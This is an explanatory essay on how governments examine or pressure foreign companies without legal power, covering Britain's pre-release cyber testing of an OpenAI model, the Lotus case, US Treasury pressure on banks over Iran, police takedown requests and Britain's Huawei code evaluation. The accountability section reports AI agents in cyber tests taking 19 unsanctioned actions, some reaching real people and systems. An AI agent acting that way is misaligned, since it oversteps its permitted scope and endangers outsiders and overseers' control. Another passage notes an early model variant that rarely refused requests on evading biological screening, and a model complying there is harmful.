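# Informal Foreign Government Oversight of Private Companies and Its Accountability Gaps

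## What counts as informal foreign oversight?

Informal foreign oversight means a government assessing, monitoring or influencing a company from another country without the legal power to compel what it asks for. A clear example is Britain's test of an American AI model in late 2026. OpenAI gave Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) a pre-release version of its model GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI tested the model on "Zero Energy", a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. The model solved the test in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI ran the model with its cyber safeguards disabled, according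 to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so its staff used a version that the public does not get. No British law obliged OpenAI to provide it. AISI cannot compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

Informal foreign oversight began before governments applied it to AI. Central banks from many countries oversee SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, though most of them have no legal authority over it. In AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are called frontier developers because they build the most capable general-purpose models. AISI was set up in November 2023 to study such models. Ten other countries have since set up similar institutes, including the US, whose institute is the Center for AI Standards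 and Innovation (CAISI).

Much of the institutes' work is pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's abilities and safeguards before its public release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) gives the dates for one private evaluator's work on the model that AISI tested: access on October 26, preliminary findings on October 30, updated versions from OpenAI on November 6, a final report on November 13, and public release on November 17. An evaluator on that schedule has only about three weeks in which its findings can change the model before release.

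### Three tests and three activities

A case counts as informal foreign oversight if the overseer is a government body, the company is based in another country, and the overseer cannot legally compel what it asks for.

AISI meets the government test because it is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. SecureBio does not, although its staff did similar work on the same model. The difference matters because a government can use its findings to advise organisations, legislate or inform allies. After the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, urged organisations to reassess their defences at once, TRT Haber reported.

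Most of what CAISI does falls outside the definition, which requires the company to be foreign. The Next Web reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving CAISI early access to their models, under a voluntary arrangement with no statutory basis. The arrangement is as informal as the British one, but these are American companies dealing with their own government, and Congress could make the testing compulsory without having to regulate companies abroad.

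Some companies straddle the line. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent, so AISI's testing of its models is only partly foreign. In what follows, the host country is the country where the company is based or where the examined work is done, and the host government is that country's government. (Investment lawyers and bank supervisors often use "host" the other way round, for the country that receives a foreign firm.)

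Whether a government can compel a company has to be judged request by request, because the same government may hold strong powers over a company in one matter and none in another. In February 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI developers must obey British data protection and equality law, and that regulators mostly check compliance after release (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). AISI assesses models before release, where those legal duties end. An earlier written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), described AISI's testing as a "voluntary collaboration" with developers that had by then covered more than 30 models. Britain can therefore enforce rules on how OpenAI handles British users' data, but can only request access to OpenAI's next model before its release.

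Assessing, monitoring and influencing are different activities, and an overseer may do one without the others. Assessing means examining a product or practice and reaching a finding, as with Zero Energy. Monitoring means keeping watch over time. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked how far open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) trail the leading closed models on cyber tasks. It put the gap at four to seven months for two recent open models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Influencing means getting a company to do something differently. AISI's stated mission includes this too, which it describes as working with developers "to ensure responsible development".

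In practice, assessing a product can easily lead to influencing it. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outer layer of biological safeguards off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request, though nobody had ordered the change. A government tester can have the same effect. Its mistakes can then do more than misinform one government, because wrong advice that the company takes alters a product used all over the world.

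### What a state may do beyond its borders

Lawyers divide jurisdiction, a state's legal authority over people and events, into the power to make rules, the power to judge cases under them, and the power to enforce them. Enforcement jurisdiction covers searching, inspecting, compelling and punishing. States often make rules about conduct abroad, and their courts often judge it, but their enforcement jurisdiction normally stops at the border.

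The classic authority is the *Lotus* case, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the world court of the League of Nations era. Just before midnight on August 2, 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, which broke in two and sank, killing eight Turks. The *Lotus* sailed on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities asked the officer of the watch, a French lieutenant named Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds. France protested, and the two governments agreed to submit the dispute to the Permanent Court.

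Turkey used all three powers in this case. Its penal code covered serious offences that foreigners committed abroad against Turkish subjects. A Turkish court applied Turkish law to Demons. The Turkish police could arrest him because the *Lotus* had stopped at a Turkish port. The article of the code that France believed the court had used applied only to offenders arrested in Turkey.

France argued that Turkey needed a positive rule of international law entitling it to prosecute. The court ruled for Turkey, reasoning that states have wide discretion to extend their laws and the reach of their courts to events abroad, except where a specific rule forbids it. It said that enforcement abroad, however, requires permission from a custom or a treaty, without which a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State".

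The American judge John Bassett Moore recorded in *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore* that the judges split six to six and the President's casting vote decided the case. The close vote is a reason for some caution about the permissive half of the ruling, which lawyers have argued over ever since. It does little to weaken the ban on states enforcing their laws abroad, because the dissenters wanted tighter limits on Turkey than the majority did.

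Suppose Parliament passed a law requiring every developer whose models people use in Britain to submit them for testing. Nothing in *Lotus* would forbid such a law, and a British court could fine a developer that broke it. But if OpenAI still refused, British inspectors could not enter its San Francisco offices, copy the model or make its engineers answer questions without American permission. Britain could act only against what the company keeps or does in Britain, such as its bank accounts, staff, contracts and sales. A developer with a large British business would therefore have to take the law seriously, while one with nothing there could ignore it with little consequence.

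An official who only asks a company to cooperate, however, exercises no power in the sense of the *Lotus* rule. AISI announced a San Francisco office in 2024, and its staff there can invite a developer to cooperate without violating the rule, as long as the developer is free to decline. Some governments take a stricter view and object even to a voluntary interview by a foreign official on their soil. The host government's attitude also matters a good deal, even where the law does not require its permission. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. A reversal of the American position made that possible, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

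### Neighbouring practices

Informal oversight is most easily confused with extraterritorial law, because both may involve the same people and tests. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the EU's AI Act, a published statute, allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models and require access to them. An American developer that refuses the AI Office may therefore be breaking a law that applies to it, whereas it would break no law by refusing AISI.

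Britain's oversight could become formal. In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator with powers to compel access for testing, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The following month, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that Narayan had declined to rule out legislation. If Parliament acted on the proposal, compulsory testing of American models would no longer count as informal oversight, even if the same engineers ran the same tests.

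Treaty inspections rest on consent that the host government gave in advance, the kind of permission by treaty that the *Lotus* judges had in mind. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague visit chemical plants in member states to check that nobody is making weapons. The host country's own law requires the plant's owner to admit the inspectors, who do not work for any single foreign government.

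A government can set a condition on market access by telling foreign producers to meet a certain standard or sell elsewhere. It needs no power abroad to enforce the condition, because customs officers can stop the goods on arrival.

Inspections of foreign drug factories are a hard case for this definition of informal oversight. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, inspects plants that export drugs to the United States from India, China and other countries. Its inspectors cannot force their way into a factory, but the agency can keep the factory's products out of the United States if the owner refuses to let them in.

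When a government asks to visit a foreign factory and can ban its products if the owner refuses, the request and the import ban are best treated as two separate acts. The request passes all three tests, because a government body is asking a foreign company for something that it cannot compel. The ban is an ordinary use of enforcement power at home. The arrangement as a whole is therefore informal oversight backed by a formal power. How freely the owner can refuse depends on how much the factory sells in the importing country, and a factory that exports nothing there loses no sales by refusing.

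Splitting the case this way also shows where a complaint could go. The importer can challenge a ban in the importing country's courts because it is an official decision with legal effects, but a polite request for a tour gives a court very little to review. Most real relationships mix formal and informal elements, so a single label for the whole relationship will often mislead. AISI's requests for unreleased models are near the informal end, since it cannot bar a model from the British market if the developer refuses.

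Covert action is not informal oversight as understood here, although a literal reading of the definition would include it. An intelligence service that steals a company's files abroad is a government body with a foreign target and no legal power to compel disclosure. But the company has neither handed over the files nor published them, and informal oversight relies on material that companies provide or that anyone may lawfully examine. AISI's studies of open-weight models therefore count, even where the developer had no part in them, because anyone may lawfully examine those models.

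### Accountability

Overseers make mistakes too. eWeek reported that during AISI's cyber tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models in July 2026, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and some interacted with real people and systems outside the test. AISI identified no resulting harm and published an incident report. Whether that counts as accountability depends on how the term is defined.

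Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrow enough to check against the facts. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist, and it need not be the actor's superior.

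Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some require only reporting, justification and debate. Bovens includes consequences, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even if none follows, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. He defines consequences broadly, to include fines, forced resignations and bad publicity. Someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, typically exposes a failing and leaves it to parliament to press the minister.

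Under this definition, accountability requires a forum that can question the actor. Published information may help such a forum, but publication alone does not bring the actor before one. AISI's incident report is therefore a form of transparency, and it becomes part of accountability only if a forum takes it up and AISI has to answer the forum's questions.

The definition can be applied twice in informal oversight, to the company and to the government overseeing it. A developer that opens its model to AISI gives something like an account of itself, and a damaging published finding would be a consequence. Obligation is the weak element, because Bovens requires that the actor feel bound to come forward, and a volunteer can stop. The overseeing government needs its own forum to answer to. For AISI the natural candidate is Parliament, but even that relationship can be loose. The House of Commons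 Business and Trade Committee complained in a letter to AISI that its request for a meeting in July 2026 had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date AISI then proposed fell in a recess. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, not an account of AISI's testing, but it still had to write a letter to get a usable date from part of a British ministry. An American developer with a grievance about a British test, or an American user of the model, has no seat on that committee and cannot vote for its members.

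## Why do companies comply when they could refuse?

A company may comply with a request it could lawfully refuse because it benefits from cooperating, or because it fears how the government might respond to a refusal. Governments can influence both motives in several ways, and companies rarely say publicly which one mattered.

### The levers

Access to the overseeing government's market is often the strongest reason to comply. A company that earns a lot in a country has to consider what officials there could do to its sales, even when their request has no legal force. The United States has an extreme version of this power because so much of the world's trade is in dollars. Foreign banks usually need accounts at American banks to make dollar payments, and the US government can order the American banks to close them. Katzenstein (2015), in *Dollar Unilateralism*, calls losing these accounts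 in effect a death penalty for a foreign bank.

Companies may comply to avoid a future law. If a company refuses a request, legislators may make it compulsory, on terms less favorable to the company. They may also respond with laws on other subjects. *When Platforms Do the State's Bidding, Who Is Accountable?* (Keller, 2022) lists new rules on tax, competition and privacy among the consequences an online platform might expect if it refuses. Keller once handled government removal demands as the legal lead for Google's web search. Narayan's refusal to rule out compulsory testing gave AI developers this kind of reason to keep cooperating with Britain, and Canada was in a similar position when it pressed OpenAI in 2026.

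Companies have a reason to comply when the government is also a potential customer. A company that hopes to sell software to a health service or a defence ministry will not want a reputation there for refusing the same government's security testers. Outsiders can seldom see this pressure, since officials rarely have to explain why they never approached a particular supplier.

Officials can pressure a company by threatening its reputation. They can tell its customers, investors and other regulators something damaging, or simply that the company refused to cooperate. This takes the government very little effort.

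Companies may comply without being threatened because the government offers useful help. The Zero Energy test, for example, showed OpenAI how well its model could attack a company network. Government testers may also know from classified sources how hostile states and criminals attack, and a company cannot buy that knowledge from a private evaluator.

### A simple decision rule

These considerations fit into one inequality. A company cooperates when

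B + pL > C

where B is the benefit of cooperating, p is the chance that the government retaliates if the company refuses, L is the loss that retaliation would bring, and C is the cost of giving access. C includes leaks, delay to a product, anger at home and the precedent, since a company that says yes to one government will find it harder to say no to the next.

With the invented values B = 2, p = 0.2, L = 50 and C = 8, the left side is 2 + 0.2 × 50 = 12, which exceeds 8, so the company cooperates. If the company's own government objects and this adds 10 to C, C rises to 18 and the company refuses. The White House's request to withhold models from AISI raised C for American developers in this way.

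In the first calculation, the company would not have complied for the benefit alone, because 2 is less than 8. It complied because it feared retaliation, and any p above 0.12 would have been enough. When the possible loss is enormous, a much smaller p is enough. With L = 1,000, the company would comply if the chance of retaliation were just above 0.6 percent. Officials from a country with a very large market therefore do not need to threaten anyone, as long as the company believes there is a very small chance of retaliation.

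The rule also defines "voluntary" fairly precisely. Cooperation is voluntary if B exceeds C, because the company would cooperate even if it feared nothing. If B is less than C and only pL makes up the difference, the company cooperates out of fear. Outsiders see the same consent in both cases, because p is the executives' belief and they have little reason to disclose it.

### The US Treasury's campaign against Iran's banks

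In early 2006, US law barred Americans from most business with Iran, but many foreign banks could still lawfully serve Iranian customers. That January, Stuart Levey, the Treasury's under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, read in a Bahraini newspaper that a big Swiss bank had stopped doing business with Iran. *Stuart Levey's War* (Wright, 2008) reports that the article gave him the idea of asking other banks to do the same. A month later he proposed a plan to Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, who backed it. Katzenstein points out an advantage of going straight to the banks, which is that Russia and China could veto sanctions at the United Nations, but a veto matters much less if banks everywhere are already applying American policy.

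Levey told bankers that a bank was only as reputable as its clients, and that Iran was financing extremists and pursuing missile and nuclear technology. He also argued that Iranian business was risky in ordinary banking terms, because Iran had weak controls on money laundering and had asked foreign banks to remove traces of Iranian involvement from payments. Specifics from American intelligence were important to his method, such as the $50 million that Iran's Bank Saderat had sent through a London subsidiary to a charity affiliated with Hezbollah. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *To Deal With Iran, Treasury Dept. Addresses Its Private-Sector Financiers*, he said that companies traditionally try to get around sanctions, but shy away from a particular Iranian programme once someone has linked it to terrorism or nuclear proliferation.

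Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, opened the campaign in the autumn of 2006 by meeting bank executives in Singapore. By the following March, Treasury officials had met more than 40 banks, according to *Testimony of Stuart Levey* (2007). By November 2008, Levey had made more than 80 foreign visits and talked to more than five dozen banks, and more than 80 banks had curtailed business with Iran, according to Wright. One European bank official told Wright that the bank's Iranian business had fallen from hundreds of millions of dollars a year to nothing. Chinese banks never told Levey that they would stop making deals with Iran. "They just stop," he said. Iranian businesses increasingly had to pay for imports in advance and in cash. Small banks in Europe and Asia took over some of the business at high prices, and goods kept crossing the Gulf from Dubai.

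It is hard to tell how much of this the visits caused. Few banks would admit to cutting back, and the visits coincided with UN sanctions and with warnings about Iran from the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering. The Treasury also applied formal penalties from the start. In *Prepared Remarks of Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence Stuart Levey*, Levey dated the campaign to September 2006, when the Treasury cut Bank Saderat off from the American financial system. He said that only a handful of major banks had left Iran or sharply reduced their business there at that point, but that all except a few had done so two years later.

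Levey called the banks' withdrawal voluntary, and Paulson told Wright, "We never threaten," but foreign bankers insisted to her that the threats were always implicit. Levey's Senate testimony gives some support to both accounts. He said banks outside the reach of US law still followed American blacklists for two reasons. Most bankers did not want to help terrorists or weapons programmes, and keeping a few blacklisted customers was not worth the risk of public scrutiny or of regulatory action that might affect a bank's business with the United States. The first reason falls under B in the decision rule and the second under pL. He also told senators that anyone still tempted to deal with a blacklisted party understood that "they may be next".

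Later penalties further blurred the line between persuasion and law. In January 2009 the British bank Lloyds TSB agreed to forfeit $350 million over sanctions violations, according to the Justice Department's *Lloyds TSB Bank Plc Agrees to Forfeit $350 Million* (2009). In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to plead guilty and pay $8.97 billion, mostly over Sudan. The United States could reach these banks because their payments had passed through American institutions. Abely and Anderson (2026) explain that the government prohibits any transaction with a sanctioned party, even if it only passes through the US financial system, which covers essentially all noncash use of the dollar. American officials did not have to enforce anything on French soil, so the *Lotus* rule was no obstacle. Pressure over business in other currencies remained informal, because a bank that served Iranians only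 in euros might break no American law. Levey complained in 2007 that some banks had dropped their Iranian business in dollars but not yet in other currencies.

The record of BNP Paribas also shows that visible compliance can be misleading, because a company can satisfy a visiting official by withdrawing from one line of business while continuing others. Newsweek (2010) reported that in early 2008, under pressure from Levey, BNP Paribas and another French bank stopped issuing letters of credit (a bank's promise to pay a seller) for the Iranian deals of Reliance, an Indian company that supplied Iran with gasoline. Yet BNP Paribas later admitted to more than $650 million of transactions involving entities tied to Iran, and these continued into 2012, according to the Justice Department's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*.

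In 2010 Congress made the implicit threat explicit with a sanctions law that let the Treasury cut off from the American market any foreign bank that did significant business with blacklisted Iranian banks. Levey's successor, Cohen, told the Senate in *Addressing Potential Threats from Iran* (2011) that officials had since told banks, regulators and government agencies in nearly 50 countries that a bank could have access to the American market or deal with those Iranian banks, but not both. These meetings may have looked much like the earlier ones, but the officials were now explaining a legal penalty.

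The method worked less well when the Obama administration used it to encourage foreign banks to return to Iran after the 2015 nuclear deal lifted some sanctions. The banks mostly stayed away. In The Weekly Standard's *Former Top Treasury Official*, Levey attributed this to Iran's continuing support for terrorism and other illicit activities. Fear of a later change in American policy would also explain it, and would have been reasonable. By 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was warning 16 global banks about Iran's covert banking network, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Treasury chief meets with global banks on Iran oil sanctions*.

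### Requests to take down posts

Police and prosecutors use similar methods on social media companies. Britain's counter-terrorism police and Europol, the EU's police agency, both run internet referral units, which are teams of officials that look for harmful posts and ask platforms to remove them. These requests generally rely on the platform's terms of service rather than on a law, which lets officials ask for more. Keller quotes the EU's counterterrorism coordinator as saying that these terms "often go further than national legislation". Some units have asked platforms to remove scholarly articles and Grateful Dead recordings. After criticism from human rights groups, the European Parliament rejected a provision that would have written such referrals into the EU's regulation on terrorist content.

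London's Metropolitan Police made requests of this kind about drill, a style of rap popular among young Black Londoners. In January 2022 the force emailed Meta, the American owner of Instagram, about a new track by the rapper Chinx (OS). The Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) gives a full account of what followed. (Meta created the board to review its content decisions, and the board's rulings on individual posts bind the company.) The police said the track could lead to retaliation between gangs, but did not allege that it broke the law. Meta decided that the lyrics, which refer to a shooting in 2017, contained a veiled threat, and it removed a 21-second clip that a music account had posted. Its staff removed 52 other posts containing the track, its automated systems removed another 112, and Chinx (OS) lost his account.

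Meta does not normally allow appeals against decisions of this type, but it mistakenly let the person who had posted the clip appeal. An ordinary reviewer, who had not seen the information from the police, found no violation and restored the clip. Eight days later, after a second police request, Meta removed it again. In this rough comparison, police involvement changed the result, but one case cannot establish whether that was because of the information the police provided or their authority.

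The board overturned the removal in November 2022 because Meta had too little evidence of a credible threat. Meta maintained that it had assessed the lyrics independently, but the police had supplied both the complaint and the local context that Meta used to judge it. Meta had also read "mash" as cannabis, while the board's experts read it as a gun.

The board used a freedom of information request to find out how common such requests were. The police first reported making 286 requests about drill to social media and streaming companies between June 2021 and May 2022, 255 of which led to removals. Three months later they corrected the figures to 992 requests and 879 removals, a removal rate of 89 percent. Meta's platforms received 28 of the requests and removed content in response to 24. According to the Metropolitan Police Service's *Freedom of Information Request Reference No* (2023), the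 force made no requests about any other kind of music and had no written policy on when to make them. Nobody had told the Instagram user that the police were involved. The board could overrule Meta but had no authority over the police, who replied that platforms "make their own decisions", as The Financial Gazette's *Instagram ‘wrong’ to take down drill music video* reported.

Israel's Cyber Unit, part of the State Attorney's Office, makes requests on a much larger scale. It sent platforms 2,241 reports in 2016 and 19,606 in 2019. Platforms removed 76.5 percent of the reported posts in 2016 and about 90 percent in 2019. Most of the reports go to Facebook. No judge reviews the unit's assessments, but its own procedure allows it to report a post only if the post appears to break both Israeli criminal law and the platform's terms, and if the likely harm outweighs the interest in free expression.

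Two civil rights groups asked Israel's High Court of Justice to stop the practice. They argued that the unit was deciding what speech was criminal without a court and without hearing the people affected, as Shadmy and Shany explain in Lawfare. The unit replied that it was not exercising government authority, because the platforms made every decision. In *Adalah Legal Center for Arab Minority Rights in Israel v. State Attorney's* (2021), the court rejected that argument but still denied the petition. Justice Hanan Melcer reasoned that a government agency differs from a private person who reports a post, because it deals with the platform repeatedly and may act against it in other ways. He concluded that the unit's requests were governmental acts that needed a legal basis, and he found one in the government's general residual power, which cannot justify infringing basic rights.

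Whether the requests infringed basic rights depended on whether the platforms really decided for themselves. The petitioners had brought no evidence on this and had not made the platforms parties to the case. Melcer also criticised the unit for not documenting the content of the posts it reported and not publishing its procedure, and he recommended considering a mechanism to review its work afterwards. The poor records were a serious problem for any future challenge, since a petitioner would need good records to supply the evidence the court had found missing.

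### Is such compliance voluntary?

American lawyers use "jawboning" to mean official pressure on a private company to do something that the officials have not ordered and perhaps could not order. They also use "agency threat" when a regulator hints that a new rule or a prosecution may follow. The leading case is *Bantam Books* (1963), which Keller compares with the Israeli case. A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors intimidating notices about titles it found objectionable, and the distributors withdrew the books. The US Supreme Court held the commission's practice unconstitutional, partly because no judge supervised it, but did not forbid all private consultation between police and distributors. Keller notes that the Israeli unit made no threats, and that two scholars of jawboning, Derek Bambauer and Genevieve Lakier, have both written that an apparent lack of coercion would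 complicate a challenge under American law too.

Keller thinks that whether the company felt coerced is the wrong question. A platform may care so little about one person's post that it deletes it without feeling any pressure, but the person still loses the post. In the decision rule, C is then close to zero, and almost any p is enough for the platform to comply. She adds that platforms wrote many of their rules under government pressure, so a removal under those rules is weak evidence that the platform chose freely.

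High removal rates do not show why platforms comply, because officials may mostly report posts that the platforms would have removed anyway. The refusals are more informative. Keller estimates that platforms refused roughly 20,000 of the Cyber Unit's items in 2019, and infers that the unit often reported lawful speech. Her figure assumes ten items in each report, but the only information in the judgment is that reports at times contained tens or hundreds of links. If each report contained one item, platforms would have refused about 2,000. On either count, the unit made many requests that platforms thought were wrong, but the platforms also felt able to refuse them, which is some evidence against coercion.

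Governments defend informal requests as quicker and less coercive than laws. A post that incites violence can spread within hours, and Israeli courts could hardly hold tens of thousands of hearings a year. Keller concedes that requiring a judge to review every post might leave no public accountability at all. A company can also decline a request without breaking the law, whereas a statute would bind every company and carry penalties. Officials can drop a mistaken request more easily than a legislature can repeal a mistaken law, which is useful in a fast-changing industry.

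The defence is reasonable for urgent cases, but the need for speed does not explain why a unit should keep poor records or why users should never learn that the police were involved. Slowness is also not the only reason governments lack a law. Bills to give Israeli courts wider powers to remove posts failed to pass, and the unit kept making requests without them.

A company's freedom to refuse also protects people better when the company itself stands to lose by complying. An AI developer that hands over an unreleased model risks its secrets and its release date, so it has good reason to bargain over the terms. A platform that deletes a rapper's clip or a bank that drops a small customer loses almost nothing. Katzenstein describes how European banks, responding to American financial pressure, closed the accounts of many money-transfer businesses that they thought might be used for laundering.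 About 40 percent of Somalis depended on such transfers, and they had no say in the banks' decision.

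## What did Britain learn from examining Huawei's equipment?

From 2010, Britain examined the products of Huawei, a Chinese company that makes equipment for telephone and broadband networks. Huawei had more at stake than the platforms and banks that did what officials asked, because Britain wanted to read its source code, the text that programmers write to make software. British analysts found serious faults, and the government published them. Huawei fixed many of the faults but did not fix the way it made software, and Britain eventually legislated.

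### The arrangement in Banbury

Huawei entered British networks through BT, the former state telephone monopoly. BT told officials in 2003 that Huawei was interested in its £10 billion network upgrade, and signed a contract with the company in 2005. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians who scrutinise the intelligence agencies, reported in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013) that officials did not tell ministers about the security questions until 2006.

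As other operators began buying from Huawei, the government took its concerns to the company and suggested a test centre. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff. The staff had to be British nationals and pass the same vetting as intelligence officers, which gave GCHQ a veto over who worked there. The centre's director in its early years had spent four decades at GCHQ.

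Each year the operators, GCHQ and the centre agreed which products to examine, and GCHQ approved the list. Huawei supplied the hardware and the source code. The analysts searched for vulnerabilities, either in a single product or in a replica of an operator's network. From 2012 they reported their findings to GCHQ, the affected operators and Huawei's engineers at the same time. They could delay telling Huawei about a vulnerability of national significance until operators had protected themselves, and did so in 2019.

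No law required Huawei to do any of this. It had a written agreement with the government, but the arrangements for delivering code and making engineers available were informal until after 2013. The centre needed the code for each product and for the software platform beneath it, and Huawei did not begin releasing both until March 2012, sixteen months after the centre opened. Operators also took part by choice, and only three of the five that used Huawei's products used the centre.

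The government had more power over the operators than over Huawei. Under the Telecommunications Act 1984, ministers could order an operator to buy only approved products. Officials expected such an order to lead to a court challenge and to require the government to compensate the operator for its losses. Huawei's British subsidiary had to obey British law, but Huawei developed its software in China, where British officials could see only what the company chose to show them.

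Huawei probably cooperated mainly to help its business in other countries. The United States and Australia were treating the company as a security risk, and the Intelligence and Security Committee thought Huawei had a strong commercial interest in using Britain to prove itself trustworthy to other governments. This gave Huawei a reason to let Britain examine its equipment, but less reason to make expensive changes that customers outside Britain wouldn't notice.

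### A company policing itself

The committee had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre. When it learned otherwise, it objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. GCHQ replied that Huawei's own employees had more influence over its headquarters than outside contractors would have, and could use the company's internal database of defects, which Huawei almost never opened to outsiders. The committee was not persuaded, pointing out that better engineering would not protect Britain against vulnerabilities planted deliberately. It recommended that GCHQ employ the staff or, at the very least, oversee and audit their work, with the government helping to select them.

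The UK government chose the most limited reform of the centre that evaluated Huawei's equipment. Kim Darroch, who led the National Security Adviser's 2013 review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre*, argued that Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would complicate access for anyone it did not employ. He also thought taxpayers might become liable for commercial losses if GCHQ stood between Huawei and its customers. He proposed instead that GCHQ lead the appointment of senior staff, that a board oversee the centre, and that outside auditors check its independence every year.

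The HCSEC Oversight Board began work in early 2014. A GCHQ director chaired it, with a Huawei executive as his deputy, and the other members came from government departments, Huawei, BT and Vodafone, according to the board's *1st Annual Report 2015*. The board reported to the National Security Adviser, who passed its conclusions to ministers and the parliamentary committee, and the government published the reports. GCHQ could settle any disagreement, but the members agreed the reports unanimously. Huawei's executives therefore endorsed severe criticism of their own company, which makes the findings hard to dismiss as hostile. The need for their agreement may have softened the wording, however.

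The accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre controlled its own budget, hiring, testing programme and reports. They found small problems but never a major one. In the first audit, they found that Huawei's British managers had been setting bonuses for the centre's staff without consulting the centre's management. In a later audit, they found that Huawei had received three reports, all on low-impact issues, before the government or operators did.

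The auditors did not assess the quality of the testing or whether the arrangement was sensible. GCHQ assessed the staff's technical competence itself, so it was partly judging a scheme it had helped design and run. What the staff wrote about their employer from 2018 onwards is better evidence of independence.

### Did the source code match the software?

In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the HCSEC Oversight Board still concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". In its *Annual Report 2018*, the board offered only "limited assurance", partly because the centre could not show that the code it read was the code that British networks ran.

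Before network equipment can run source code, a program called a compiler must translate it into a binary, a file of machine instructions. The analysts in Banbury read source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had compiled in China. If those binaries did not match the source code, the equipment could contain a flaw or a deliberate backdoor absent from the code in Banbury. Even a thorough review of the source code would then be little evidence that the network was safe.

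The centre tried to settle the matter by compiling the source code itself and comparing the result with Huawei's release, a test it called binary equivalence. Its first attempt, in 2011, failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of the code. Huawei supplied complete code in 2017, but the centre still could not reproduce most of the binaries.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* explains why. Huawei's engineers compiled software on machines that still contained old source code and the remains of earlier builds. Some of their tools were long out of date and could produce different binaries from the same source. Components with identical version numbers differed significantly. As a result, even Huawei could not be sure what a given product contained. The mismatch could therefore have arisen without malicious intent, but it also prevented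 the centre from ruling out such intent.

By early 2018 Huawei and the centre had a repeatable build for one product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. The centre had verified eight builds by the end of 2019. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had taken over GCHQ's role, doubted that this would last, because Huawei was matching the builds as a special project for Britain rather than through a well-run development process that would produce them routinely. The code was also of poor quality, which a matching build could not rule out because it shows only that the analysts read the right code.

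### What was wrong with the engineering

In 2018 the centre compared two major versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station. The newer version was supposed to include the company's improvements. One test examined the software's use of OpenSSL, a free library that many products use to encrypt communications. A product should normally contain one up-to-date copy, so that engineers need to fix a newly discovered flaw only once. The older version had 70 full copies of four different releases and 304 partial copies of 14 releases. The newer one had six full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006.

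The centre also counted how often the base station's software used unsafe functions for handling memory. These functions copy data without first checking that the destination has enough room, so an attacker who sends too much data may be able to overwrite neighbouring memory and take control of the machine. Huawei's own rules, mandatory since 2013, prohibited them. On a circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, the analysts found more than 5,000 direct uses of safe memory-copying functions and more than 600 of unsafe ones, or about 11 percent unsafe. For functions that copy text, about 22 percent of uses were unsafe.

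Some of the code looked safe but was not. Programmers had defined a function with "safe" in its name that discarded the size of the destination and called the ordinary unsafe function. Elsewhere they used a safe function but gave it the length of the incoming data as the size of the destination, so the function compared a number with itself and the check always passed. The board wrote that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". An analyst who only searched the source code for the names of prohibited functions would have missed both problems.

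Many products also relied on an old operating system from another supplier. Mainstream support for that system was due to end in 2020, before Huawei planned to retire the products. The system kept all its programs in a single shared memory space, so a flaw in one could expose all the others.

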